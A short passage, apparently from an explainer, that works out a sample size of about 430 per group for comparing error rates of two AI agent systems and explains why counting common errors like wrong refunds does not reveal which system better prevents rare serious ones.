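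n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

Few organisations have 860 similar agents, but a supplier with many customers might. The supplier could get results sooner by counting ordinary errors, such as wrong refunds, because they are more common than serious incidents. That would help compare everyday costs and delays, but it wouldn't show which system is better at preventing rare, serious mistakes such as deleting a database.
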